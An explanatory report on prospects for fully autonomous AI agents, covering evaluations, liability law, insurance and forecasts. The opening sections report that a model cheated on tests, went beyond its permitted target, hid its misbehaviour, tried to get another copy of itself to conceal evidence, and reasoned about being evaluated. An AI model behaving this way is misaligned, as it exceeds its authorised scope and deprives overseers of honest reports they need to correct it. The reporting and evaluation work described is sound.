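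In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Cheating is probably most common when a task is hard or impossible to do honestly, which is also when an owner most needs to know that the agent has failed.

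Developers can fix a specific problem quickly once they know about it. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none of the cases.

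METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which makes problems harder to find and fix. In incidents that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of unwanted behaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed these problems, because the company would probably notice worse ones too. But METR might become more worried if later models show far fewer such problems, since those models could have learned to evade detection.

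METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. An agent that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently in real use. The 6,000 error-free trials in the earlier example would support an error rate below 0.05 per cent only if the agent handled real payments the same way it handled the trials. An owner could run the trials on real payments, with a person checking each one before it goes out, but the agent might still act differently once it could tell nobody was checking.

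## How do law, liability and insurance affect unsupervised use?

A company can't tell what its agent's errors will cost it until it knows who has to pay for them, even if it knows how often they happen. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents that acted without human approval, so companies and insurers have to infer who would pay from older rules on employees, products and contracts. Some laws also require a person to take part in certain decisions, however reliable the software is.

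### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

An AI agent has no money and cannot owe anyone a legal duty, so any loss it causes falls on a person or a company. The user who gave the instruction, the firm that deployed the agent or the developer that built it may have to pay. The deploying firm is often the easiest to hold responsible.

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers. It replied that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an authority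 on who is responsible for an automated agent's conduct.

It is a weak precedent in some respects, because the tribunal handles small claims and the chatbot only gave information. But if a company has to honour what its software tells a customer, it will probably struggle to deny responsibility for a payment its software made. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat agents as independent actors.

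Under the law of agency, an employer is bound by a contract that an employee signs within the authority the employer gave, or appeared to give. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this law to software and finds that its usual remedies may not work. The threat of dismissal encourages an employee to take care but has no effect on a program, and a manager cannot easily monitor an agent that acts very quickly for reasons nobody can interpret.

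An agent's authority can also be unclear. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which methods are acceptable. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises companies to set in advance which amounts, merchants and timing are permitted and how much discretion the agent has, and to keep a record of the authorisation.

Making the developer pay is harder. Developers' contracts often exclude liability for indirect losses, so a business whose agent deletes its database may have to bear most of the cost. Outsiders who haven't signed those contracts can try other legal claims. Shapira and colleagues mention two that legal scholars have proposed: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, which would require a developer to give up profits it made unfairly at others' expense.

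Scholars disagree about how well existing law fits AI agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the law needs only modest changes, because courts already handle similar problems. In medical malpractice cases, for example, nobody can be certain that better treatment would have saved the patient. He suggests that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims, because American manufacturers are generally liable for such defects even if they were careful.

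Under negligence law, a defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether this rule is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk of an agent harming outsiders, because a victim might then have no claim against anyone. Blycha and colleagues are less worried about this gap. They argue that a company only needs to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, and that published incidents have made unauthorised, irreversible actions foreseeable. On this view, a company that gives an agent access to its customers' data today cannot claim that a deletion was unforeseeable.

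The European Union is making developers' liability clearer for consumers but not for businesses. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers the loss of personal data files but not of data used for professional purposes, so a family whose agent deleted its photographs might have a claim, while a company that lost its customer records would not. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

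American courts and legislators may also shift more of the cost to developers. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents and models, including the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested these models without adequate safeguards. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called in September for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

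### Amazon against Perplexity

The most important American ruling of 2026 on an AI agent that acted, rather than gave advice, came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store, but the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser kept shopping there for users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

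In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop its Comet agent from accessing Amazon's store. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that a user's consent might not be enough under this ruling if the website's owner had refused permission. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the order in August. The law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the court read "whoever" as meaning a person and considered the agent a tool. Because Comet runs on the user's computer and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the store. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

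This outcome protects developers, but the same reasoning could make users responsible for more of what their agents do. However, the court limited its ruling to the facts before it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the result might differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, and that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. The case also did not involve an agent's mistake, so the ruling does not determine who would have to pay for the extra 99 kettles if Comet bought 100 instead of one.

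### How legal uncertainty favours human review

Uncertain liability can make a company keep human review even when its agent is very accurate. In the earlier example, a $20 review caught 80 per cent of errors and each error cost $50,000, so review saved money only if the agent's error rate was above 0.05 per cent. A company whose agent had an error rate of 0.04 per cent would save money by dropping review. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a court would make the company pay $500,000 for an error instead of $50,000, the average cost of an error rises to $95,000 and the break-even error rate falls to about 0.026 per cent. The company should then keep human review for the same agent.

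Human review may also reduce the damages from errors it fails to catch. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see unexpected behaviour by an AI system as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A company can answer that charge better if it can name the person who checked the work than if it let the agent run alone. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that organisations keep human sign-off partly so that someone remains accountable.

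Removing human review can also weaken a company's case when it sues for fraud. Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, sued traders in London over about £1.4 billion in tax refunds that it said they had obtained by fraud. In 2025, the High Court found that SKAT's system had paid whenever someone submitted a completed form. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* explains that the traders might have exploited such a system, but neither the system nor anyone at SKAT had been led to believe their claims. An agent that reads and assesses documents might count as relying on them, but companies can't be sure until a court decides.

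Uncertainty does not always make companies more careful. A start-up with $100,000 in assets cannot pay a $5 million judgment, so its owners have little reason to spend money preventing harm beyond $100,000. Other firms may expect victims to struggle to prove what the agent did. Large companies with valuable assets and reputations have the strongest legal reasons to keep people involved.

### When does the law require a person?

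Many high-stakes tasks have no legal requirement for human approval. The main exceptions cover decisions about individuals and work reserved for licensed professionals.

| Rule | Work it covers | What it requires | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight under the EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products | Trained people who can monitor, override and stop the system | No. It applies from December 2027 to listed uses and August 2028 to products |
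| EU data protection law | Decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on an individual | A human decision or, under certain exceptions, a right to human review | Yes |
| California's law on health insurance | Refusing treatment as medically unnecessary | A decision by a licensed clinician | Yes |
| Professional licensing | Work such as prescribing drugs, representing clients in court and signing company audits | A licensed person who takes responsibility | Yes, except where a regulator grants an exemption |

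The AI Act's oversight rule probably allows companies to let most high-risk systems act without prior approval, as long as a competent person is watching and can intervene. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where the Act generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

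The Act also regulates particular uses rather than all high-stakes ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that these rules apply to an agent as a stand-alone system only if its use is on the Act's list. The list includes ranking job applicants but not paying suppliers, even if one wrong payment could bankrupt the company. This is awkward for general agents, which can move from an unlisted use to a listed one within a day. A firm that turns an ordinary office assistant into a hiring tool can take on the developer's legal duties.

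Data protection law binds companies that use agents in the EU. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, such as an automatic refusal of an online loan. A company may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review, but only after the decision. Token human involvement does not exempt a company from the rule. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A 2025 Act relaxed Britain's version of the rule but kept the right to human intervention.

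Licensing rules are stricter because they reserve the work for licensed people. A lawyer may use an agent to draft a motion but remains responsible for what is filed, as the court held in the Butler Snow case. Regulators can change these rules for a defined task, as Utah did for its prescription pilots. An exemption for a general agent would be much harder to write, because regulators would have to decide which parts of which professions it could practise.

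Outside these areas, unsupervised use is often legal. Nobody needs a licence to let an agent delete files, change a company's software or transfer the company's own money. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by 49 US states, recognises contracts made between two electronic agents even when no person has reviewed the terms. An OpenClaw owner who leaves approvals off is therefore probably not breaking the law, but may have to pay for whatever the agent does.

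### Britain's law for driverless cars

Britain has decided in advance who is responsible for one autonomous task, driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company agrees to be responsible for how it drives. The car must also be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring or controlling it. The Act's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

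While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light. That person must still take over when the car signals them to with enough notice, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and passengers' seat belts. When nobody on board has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator takes on further duties. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer compensate people injured by a self-driving car, so victims do not have to work out which piece of software failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

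This arrangement depends on the task being narrow. People can establish when the car was driving itself, and regulators can compare it with human drivers. There is no equivalent standard for an assistant that both pays bills and negotiates leases. A government could copy the British model for a single office task, such as paying invoices below a fixed limit, and make the developer liable for errors. That would make narrow agents more attractive to companies, but it wouldn't settle who pays when a general agent fails.

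### Why insurers find general agents hard to price

Insurance could make uncertain liability bearable by turning a possible large loss into a regular premium. Until recently, many business policies covered AI by default because they did not mention it, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers are now ending this default coverage.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from products and completed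 work. The definition of generative AI includes systems that create text or code, so it probably includes most agents that run on language models.

Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but nobody has published how many policies contain them. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this claim because her company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, but it fits the other reports.

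Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for AI risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than expected, according to Rooprai and Saini's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Other insurers, including Beazley and QBE, are reviewing whether an agent fits their policies' definition of a cyber attacker. The answer could matter to a firm like PocketOS, which lost its data without anyone breaking in. The start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

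Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and AI agents have produced few. Even a long claims record would be hard to use for a general agent, because an agent that handled email last year might handle payroll next year, where the possible losses are very different.

Xu and colleagues therefore argue that "general-purpose agents are not insurable objects by themselves." They propose that insurers cover a defined role, with fixed permissions and a record of the agent's actions, and base the price on the customer, the task and those actions. In their simulated portfolio, a flat price for each product was off by an average of $17,700 per job. It overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. Their method cut the average error to $569. No insurer has published a suitable claims history, so the data had to be simulated,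 and the results show only that the method works if its assumptions about losses are right.

A further problem is that many customers use the same few models. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent make correlated mistakes, which do not average out across companies. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $50,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $5 million a year and will almost never pay more than $6.5 million. A premium of $650 per firm would cover the claims in nearly every year, before costs and profit.

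The same 1 per cent risk could instead come entirely from a faulty update that would hit all 10,000 firms at once. The average annual cost would still be $5 million, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the remaining year. Adding customers would not reduce this risk, because they would all claim in the same year. The insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve, cap its payments, buy insurance of its own or exclude this kind of failure. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the government might have to cover part of such losses.

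Insurers may impose human review where the law does not. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) predicts that cover and premiums in this young market will depend increasingly on permission controls, monitoring and thresholds above which a person must approve an action. A company that needs insurance to satisfy its lenders or customers would have to accept such terms, even if its agent were accurate enough to work alone.

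### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, rejects full autonomy on ethical grounds. It examines 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, at five levels of autonomy to show that risk grows with each level. At the first four levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can block a dangerous function. A fully autonomous agent writes its own code, so it could cause breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

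The paper's main historical example is from 1980, when American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and her colleagues conclude that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risks and benefits than fully autonomous ones, in which they "find no clear benefit".

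The missile case is a good argument for human approval when an error could kill millions, but it is less relevant to ordinary work. People in that case had time to check and independent evidence to check against. A passenger in a driverless taxi has neither, and Waymo's record suggests that requiring human drivers would lead to more injuries on the streets it serves. The paper's analysis also finds that agents can become more helpful and efficient as they gain autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with its claim of no clear benefit. One possible reply is that the paper's conclusion does not apply to a taxi, because a taxi does not write its own code.

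Xu and colleagues consider unsupervised use acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. This rule is better than a ban for losses that money can repair, but it works poorly for deaths, harm to people who never agreed to the risk and failures too large for any insurer to cover. Because they think unrestricted general agents are uninsurable, their rule would also exclude most of the agents Mitchell worries about.

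### Unwilling or unable?

An agent may be absent from high-stakes work because people choose not to use it or because it can't do the work well enough. Companies started testing prescription software soon after Utah waived its rules, so legal permission had been at least part of the obstacle. The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment had broad permissions but still needed frequent instructions, which no change in the law would have fixed.

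The two reasons are often hard to separate. A company that chooses to bar agents from high-risk decisions, as many in KPMG's surveys have done, may do so only because it considers the agents unreliable. Insurers likewise exclude AI partly because they cannot tell how often it fails. If a company would still keep human review when the law clearly allowed unsupervised use and an insurer covered the losses at a fair price, the agent's ability is probably the main obstacle.

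Companies can reverse a decision to withhold an agent much faster than they can overcome a technical limit. In early 2025, according to Mitchell and her colleagues, technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, because such an agent might drain a user's bank account. By June 2026, Goodwin was advising payment companies on how to document an agent's authority to spend.

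## How long might fully autonomous general deployments remain absent?

No publicly documented deployment meets the strict thresholds for autonomy, stakes and generality. Companies can quickly change what they permit agents to do, but it is harder to predict when agents will be good enough to do whole jobs alone, or when large institutions will trust them to. AI experts disagree about whether such changes take a few years or several decades.

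### The speed-limit argument

The best-known case for a long wait is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter of the same name, describe several "speed limits" that delay the economic effects of a new capability. Companies first have to build products, reorganise their work and comply with regulation.

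The need to learn on the job may be the tightest of these limits for agents. In Cotra and Narayanan's discussion, Narayanan accepts that an agent can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each. But he expects much of this learning to happen while agents do real tasks inside organisations. Unusual cases take time to turn up, and people may not want an agent to practise on them, especially when errors are more serious. People will put up with many poor research reports while the product improves, because each wastes an hour of the reader's time, but few will put up with many wrong payments.

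Suppose an agent mishandles a type of invoice that appears once in 10,000 payments. It would have to process about 30,000 payments to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering at least one. A company that makes 1,000 payments a month would take two and a half years to do that, while 100 such companies that pooled their records would take about nine days. But companies seldom share payment records with competitors, and a problem caused by one firm's odd accounting system would not show up in another firm's data.

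The argument is weaker where people already review an agent's work. A clerk who corrects a payment before it goes out teaches the agent much the same thing as losing the money would, at far less cost. Supervised use could therefore give agents much of the experience they need to work unsupervised, as long as reviewers notice the errors.

Narayanan thinks slow progress is the most likely outcome, but not inevitable. He told Cotra that he would take it as evidence against the speed limit if developers working mostly in a laboratory produced a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built a reliable shopping agent, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect high costs to last. In April 2025 he had seen nothing to suggest that more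 computing power alone could make agents reliable.

The Bun rewrite, in which agents reviewed each other's work, is partial evidence that AI review can work, at least in software. But the old program defined the right answer in almost every case, and there is no comparable standard for a task like planning a wedding.

### Self-driving cars as a test case

Driving is the clearest example of a high-stakes task that took much longer to automate than developers expected. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, told Patel about a truck that drove itself on roads in a 1986 demonstration at Carnegie Mellon University (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo took Karpathy around Palo Alto in a car that drove perfectly, and he thought the product was close. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public six years later,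 in part of Phoenix, and took another six years to reach about 4,000 cars.

The companies' own forecasts were often much too early.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A driverless ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford stopped funding Argo AI, its self-driving partner, in 2022 |
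| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis in the first two years of production | About 4,000 cars in its whole fleet in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

These four forecasts are well-known failures rather than a fair sample, and all of them came from people with something to sell. The first public service began only about three years later than Brin had forecast. The forecasts that missed by the widest margin were about scale. In 2012, a good forecaster would have given very different dates for the first driverless taxi ride and for driverless taxis in most cities.

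Karpathy blames the delay on the "march of nines". Like Rabanser and colleagues, he thinks each extra nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. He also suspects that driverless taxis depend on more human help than passengers realise, but he admits he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. His remark that companies have merely moved the driver out of sight goes too far, because Waymo's assistants answer questions while the software keeps control.

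Software agents differ from cars in ways that could make the wait shorter. Patel argued to Karpathy that much of the decade went on teaching cars to see and to cope with slightly unfamiliar scenes, whereas language models already have a good deal of general knowledge. He added that each extra taxi needs a car, while another copy of an agent needs only computing time. Karpathy agreed about the cost and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He was less sure about the general knowledge, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that developers need to fill.

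Other differences suggest that general agents may take longer than self-driving cars. A general agent has to do thousands of jobs rather than one, and for that reason Karpathy considers general software engineering harder than driving in some respects. He also argues that a coding error can do almost unlimited harm, for instance by leaking the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel roughly estimated that a human driver makes one mistake every seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make mistakes far more often than that, because it writes code all day and many copies can run at once.

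The comparison with driverless taxis is least useful for predicting the first unsupervised deployment. A driverless taxi company needs a fleet, maps and usually a permit before it can carry paying passengers, while the owner of a personal agent needs only a computer and a few changed settings to let it run unsupervised. An institution that wants to put a general agent in charge of its accounts is more like Waymo, because it also has to satisfy regulators, insurers and the public.

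### Karpathy's estimate of a decade

Karpathy's experience with cars shaped his view of agents. In October 2025 he rejected the slogan that this was the year of agents and called it the decade of agents instead. His standard was an agent that people would hire in place of an employee or intern, and he told Patel that agents fell short because they were not intelligent enough, could not use computers well and did not remember what people taught them. He considered these problems solvable but difficult, and said "it just feels like a decade", an intuition formed over some 15 years of watching AI predictions.

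Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80 per cent of it to agents in December. In February 2026, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), he joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May, so he now has a financial interest in the technology.

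This was a large revision, but the claim he revised was narrower than his forecast of a decade. Karpathy still advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" when the code matters. The errors had become subtler, and the agents still built on wrong assumptions without checking them or asking for clarification. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*, he describes an agent that finished a weekend's project in 30 minutes without help, but says agents still need human direction, judgement and oversight. He does not appear to have published a new date for the employee-like agent.

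The episode is a reason not to rely on anyone's intuition about timing, even that of experts who have built such systems. It also gives some support to both sides. In the field with the best automatic checks, agents improved much faster than Karpathy expected, but the weaknesses he still listed afterwards matter most when nobody is checking the agents' work.

### Why the wait could be shorter

Cotra doubts that agents need years of experience to gain each additional nine of reliability. In her discussion with Narayanan, she suggests that they are unreliable mainly because one or two abilities are still below human level: noticing and correcting their own errors, and learning from few examples. A new employee doesn't need to see every kind of faulty invoice, because most people notice when something looks odd and ask about it. An agent with both abilities at a human level might become reliable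 in a new job within days.

She also describes how developers might get there. They would train agents to check their own work, then give them a huge amount of practice in fields where it is easy to generate, such as games and code. If the skill carried over, an agent might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks, instead of 10 million, to become a competent lawyer or engineer. These numbers are only an illustration, but the timeline would depend heavily on whether the skill carried over. At 1,000 examples a day, 10 million would take 27 years and 10,000 would take 10 days.

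The evidence since then is mixed. Agents recover from many of their programming errors, but in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures on general-assistant tasks. That ability is close to the one Cotra considers decisive. Learning from few examples is even harder to assess. Cotra and Narayanan discuss tests such as learning a language from a phrasebook, but Cotra has found no satisfactory measure, because researchers can rarely be sure that a model was not trained on the material.

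Unsupervised use could also arrive before agents become much more reliable, partly because of competition. Cotra imagines a world in which chief executives keep their titles but let AI make the decisions, because every rival does the same and deciding more slowly would put them at a disadvantage. Narayanan agrees that companies are heading that way but expects the change to take decades. He compares it to the adoption of the internet, which no company could now do without. Competition can also make companies more careful, because customers will leave a bank that loses their money.

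AI reviewers may matter sooner. When an organisation replaces human reviewers with automatic ones, as Claude Code's auto mode does for many ordinary actions, its agents become more autonomous, whether or not they have improved. The pressure to replace more human reviewers is growing with the volume of work. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, another Chinese news report, describes an October 2026 post in which Karpathy writes of thousands of agents inside AI laboratories working together for weeks while human review and understanding fall behind.

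Finally, the timing of the first fully autonomous general deployment depends on the least cautious adopters. Cotra says Narayanan is mostly asking when AI will do every job, which depends on the most conservative hospitals and law firms, while she is asking when it will first do something drastic somewhere. Suppose a million people run personal agents, and only one in 100,000 would hand over all their finances and paperwork without keeping any approvals. Ten people would still do so. Everyone else's caution would keep such cases rare but would not prevent the first one.

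Some of the first adopters may be criminals, who have no compliance checks to pass and care little about harming others. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The limits they describe on the speed of adoption are therefore little help in predicting when a criminal group will first let a general agent run its operations.

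### How accurate have the forecasts been?

If forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, estimates such as Karpathy's decade may also be too long. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that what these leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18.

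| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
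| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd expected more progress than most people did, but his forecasts on the first two questions were still far too low. He says he wrongly assumed that the fast progress since 2024 would partly slow down again, and that he misread how benchmark scores rise. Progress follows a scale on which going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20.

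Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. Forecasts for tests of software engineering and computer use were also fairly close, and only the forecast for a cybersecurity test was far too low, by 20 percentage points. One-year predictions by people who followed the field closely were much better than predictions over decades.

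Most of the surprises in Todd's list were about what AI can do in tests and how much people pay for it, and none was about how often organisations let agents act unsupervised. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters therefore have a poor record on capability and a much better one on the wider economy, where Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits are supposed to apply. A forecast of unsupervised use depends on both, so shortening every estimate by the amount that people misjudged FrontierMath would be a mistake.

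### Does the assistant Narayanan asked for exist?

In April 2025, Narayanan told Cotra that it would "definitely be a big shift" if a fairly general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said people had expected such assistants almost immediately when GPT-4 came out in 2023, but unreliability, prompt injection, high costs and trouble understanding context had got in the way. If developers overcame those barriers within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

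Products that fit the description now exist. Ma's *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (2026) reports that by March 2026 early adopters were letting OpenClaw handle their calendars, email and shopping, though owners then had to install and configure it themselves. By the autumn people could choose among Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and an assistant from the start-up Instinct. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) suggests that the era of personal agents "may at last have arrived", but adds that they must first prove safe for users and helpful for businesses.

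With less than four weeks left in 2026, the test is partly met. General assistants are on sale and can do the tasks Cotra named. It is much less clear that they do them well enough, because nobody has published independent data on how often they book the wrong flight or follow instructions in a stranger's email. Prompt injection, which Narayanan listed among the barriers, remains unsolved. A sceptic can reasonably hold that the big shift has not happened yet, but would struggle to argue that such agents are still many years away.

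Narayanan does not appear to have given a public verdict on the test. His general position has changed little. In May 2026 he and four colleagues criticised Google's announcement that its agents had built an operating system for $916. Google called it the work of a single prompt, but the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and the company never defined what would count as human intervention. The five critics still accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In July, Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework remains correct unless something interrupts the pattern, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. In October, Unger and Narayanan (2026) called some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds in *Steering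 AI Beyond Automation*.

Events have also counted against Cotra's worry that AI companies would focus on speeding up their own research and put off building a good personal assistant until it became easy. OpenAI and Meta have released assistants that are still flawed, which fits Narayanan's belief that developers must learn from real use. But his argument also relied on people being reluctant to serve as test subjects, and OpenClaw's owners volunteered in large numbers.

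### Three forecasts

The arrival of fully autonomous general agents could mean the first one anywhere, the first one that a major institution authorises, or the point at which they become routine. The evidence supports a different estimate for each. The estimates below are rough judgements that use the strict thresholds.

The first fully autonomous general deployment could easily come by the end of 2027, and may already exist without outsiders knowing. A deployment counts even if the agent is unreliable. It requires only an owner willing to risk savings, records and contracts, and an agent that keeps working without asking for instructions. The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment could not keep working that way in February 2026, but newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. The best evidence of a change would be detailed accounts from owners whose agents had worked for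 months without asking a question or needing approval. If newer agents still returned to their owners every few days, the estimate should move later.

A bank, hospital group, government department or large company would need much better evidence before it authorised such an agent. Some companies already let agents change live software after automated tests, but the strict thresholds also require unsupervised high-stakes work of other kinds, such as hiring, purchasing and signing contracts. The early 2030s seem more likely than the next two years. A rough estimate from METR's trend is that going from 99% to 99.999% reliability might take three to ten years, and the institution would then have to satisfy its insurers and lawyers. An AI company may well be first, since it has the best models, knows them well and gains publicity from using them.

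Large institutions may also choose never to deploy a general agent that acts alone on high-stakes tasks. A bank can get most of the benefit from 50 narrow agents, each with its own permissions and spending limit, and it can test and insure those far more easily than one agent with access to everything. It might automate nearly all its office work and still have no such general agent. Karpathy's decade and Todd's scores are both about what agents can do, so neither helps much in predicting this choice.

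When use becomes routine depends on how fast the practice spreads after the first cases. If one large company in 1,000 had authorised such an agent by 2031 and the share doubled every year, half would have done so by 2040. If the share doubled every six months, they would reach that point in the second half of 2035. Software can spread faster than taxis, so the quicker path is possible, but the companies with the most to lose from an error will adopt last.

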